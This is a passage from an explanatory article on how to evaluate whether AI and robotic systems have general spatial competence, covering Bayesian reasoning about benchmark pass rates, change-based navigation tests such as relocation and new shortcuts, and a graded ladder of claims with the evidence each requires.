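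### How much should a pass change our minds?

Some passes are weak evidence of general spatial competence, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 systems have general spatial competence and the other 800 have only a narrow skill at mapping. On a standard mapping test, 90% of the general systems and 80% of the narrow ones pass. On a second, independent test, 90% of the general systems pass but only 10% of the narrow ones do.

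| Stage | General systems left | Narrow systems left | Chance that a remaining system is general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| After passing the mapping test | 180 | 640 | 22% |
| After passing both tests | 162 | 64 | 72% |

Each pass multiplies the odds that a system is general by the ratio of the two pass rates. That ratio is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, for the mapping test and 0.9/0.1, or 9, for the second test. A system would have to pass nineteen more independent tests like the first to raise the odds as much as passing the second would.

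Independence is a strong assumption. If the narrow systems that passed the first test had a 40% chance of passing the second, because the same trick often works on both, the final figure would be only 39%. Ten mapping benchmarks that reward the same skill may therefore give little more evidence than one.

Failing the second test would lower the chance that the system is general from 22% to 3%. But if an awkward answer format meant that only 40% of general systems passed, a failure would lower the chance only to 16%, which illustrates Firestone's warning.

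Nobody has measured these pass rates, and the rate for narrow systems is the hardest to estimate. The equivalent rate for people is probably low, because a person with one spatial skill tends to have the others. Experiments in Mercier (2026) suggest that people judge one another's ability in roughly this way, from past success and the difficulty of the task. In this calculation, Rodney Brooks's warning, which Inframethodology's *Performance and Competence* also discusses, is against using the human pass rates for a machine.

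### Tests that would show more

Tolman distinguished narrow strip maps, which cover little more than a route, from comprehensive maps of the surroundings. *Cognitive Maps in Bemazed Rats, and Humans*, from Mapping as Process, quotes his observation that the difference shows only when something changes. Most of the tests below therefore change something after the system has learned a building.

| Test | What the examiner does | What a pass rules out | What might still pass |
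|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked route | Closes a door on the usual route | A memorised list of moves | Heading for the goal and following walls |
| New shortcut | Opens a direct way that used to be closed | Knowledge only of routes already travelled | Path integration |
| Moved objects | Rearranges furniture between visits and asks what changed | A map fixed at the first visit | Comparing old and new pictures |
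| Relocation without warning | Covers the sensors and carries the system to another room | Path integration alone | Recognising a familiar view |
| Changed sensors | Fits a different lens or mounts the camera lower | A skill tied to one camera's images | Geometry that designers built in for each sensor |
| Reporting uncertainty | Asks for a margin of error and compares it with the actual errors | Accuracy without any sense of its limits | Margins learned for one kind of building |
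| Untrained task | Asks, for example, where one loudspeaker would reach the most rooms | A map that serves only the task it was built for | General knowledge of buildings |

The last column gives a reason to combine the tests. *Functional Considerations in Animal Navigation* concludes that shortcuts, often considered a critical test of a cognitive map, are computationally rather simple. Relocation has a similar weakness. Duval (2019), in *Cognitive architecture of spatial reorientation*, defends the theory that animals reorient with a specialised mechanism that uses only the geometry of large surfaces. But path integration fails after relocation, and recognising a view isn't enough to find a shortcut to a place that is out of sight, so a system that is moved without warning and then takes a new shortcut must have connected the view to a layout.

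A system that only follows walls may eventually get round a blocked door, so the examiner should record the length of the detour. When objects have been moved, the examiner should first check that the system can see the change, so that poor vision isn't mistaken for a failure to update the map.

Engineers could write a special routine for any of these tests if they knew about it in advance. Relocation, for example, is already well known in robotics as the kidnapped robot problem. The examiner should therefore keep the details of the tests secret, run them all on the same unmodified system, and report how much training and built-in help the system had.

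### A ladder of claims

Claims about a system's spatial ability range from very modest to very ambitious, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "Accurate on this dataset" | An error figure with its alignment settings, counting every run, including failures |
| "Accurate in places of this kind" | New places, hidden ground truth, varied light and movement, and settings fixed beforehand |
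| "Maps and locates itself without help" | The same results without supplied poses, room counts or lists of objects |
| "Navigates by a map" | Short detours, new shortcuts, recovery after relocation, and routes that change to match when researchers alter the internal map |
| "Keeps its map up to date and knows its limits" | Correct reports of moved objects, and margins of error that match the actual errors |
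| "Spatially competent in buildings" | Success at untrained tasks and with changed sensors, in many buildings |
| "Generally spatially competent" | Similar success from handling small objects to crossing a city, with little new training, and fair comparisons with people |

A system can have some evidence for a higher claim without having any for a lower one. DAAAM used the same kind of graph to answer questions about places and times and to find the objects for a task, which is part of what "spatially competent in buildings" requires. But DAAAM was given the true poses in all its tests, so they provide no evidence that it "maps and locates itself without help". BSC-Nav's real robot located itself using its laser scanner and SLAM program, so we can credit that ability to the robot but not to GPT-4o.
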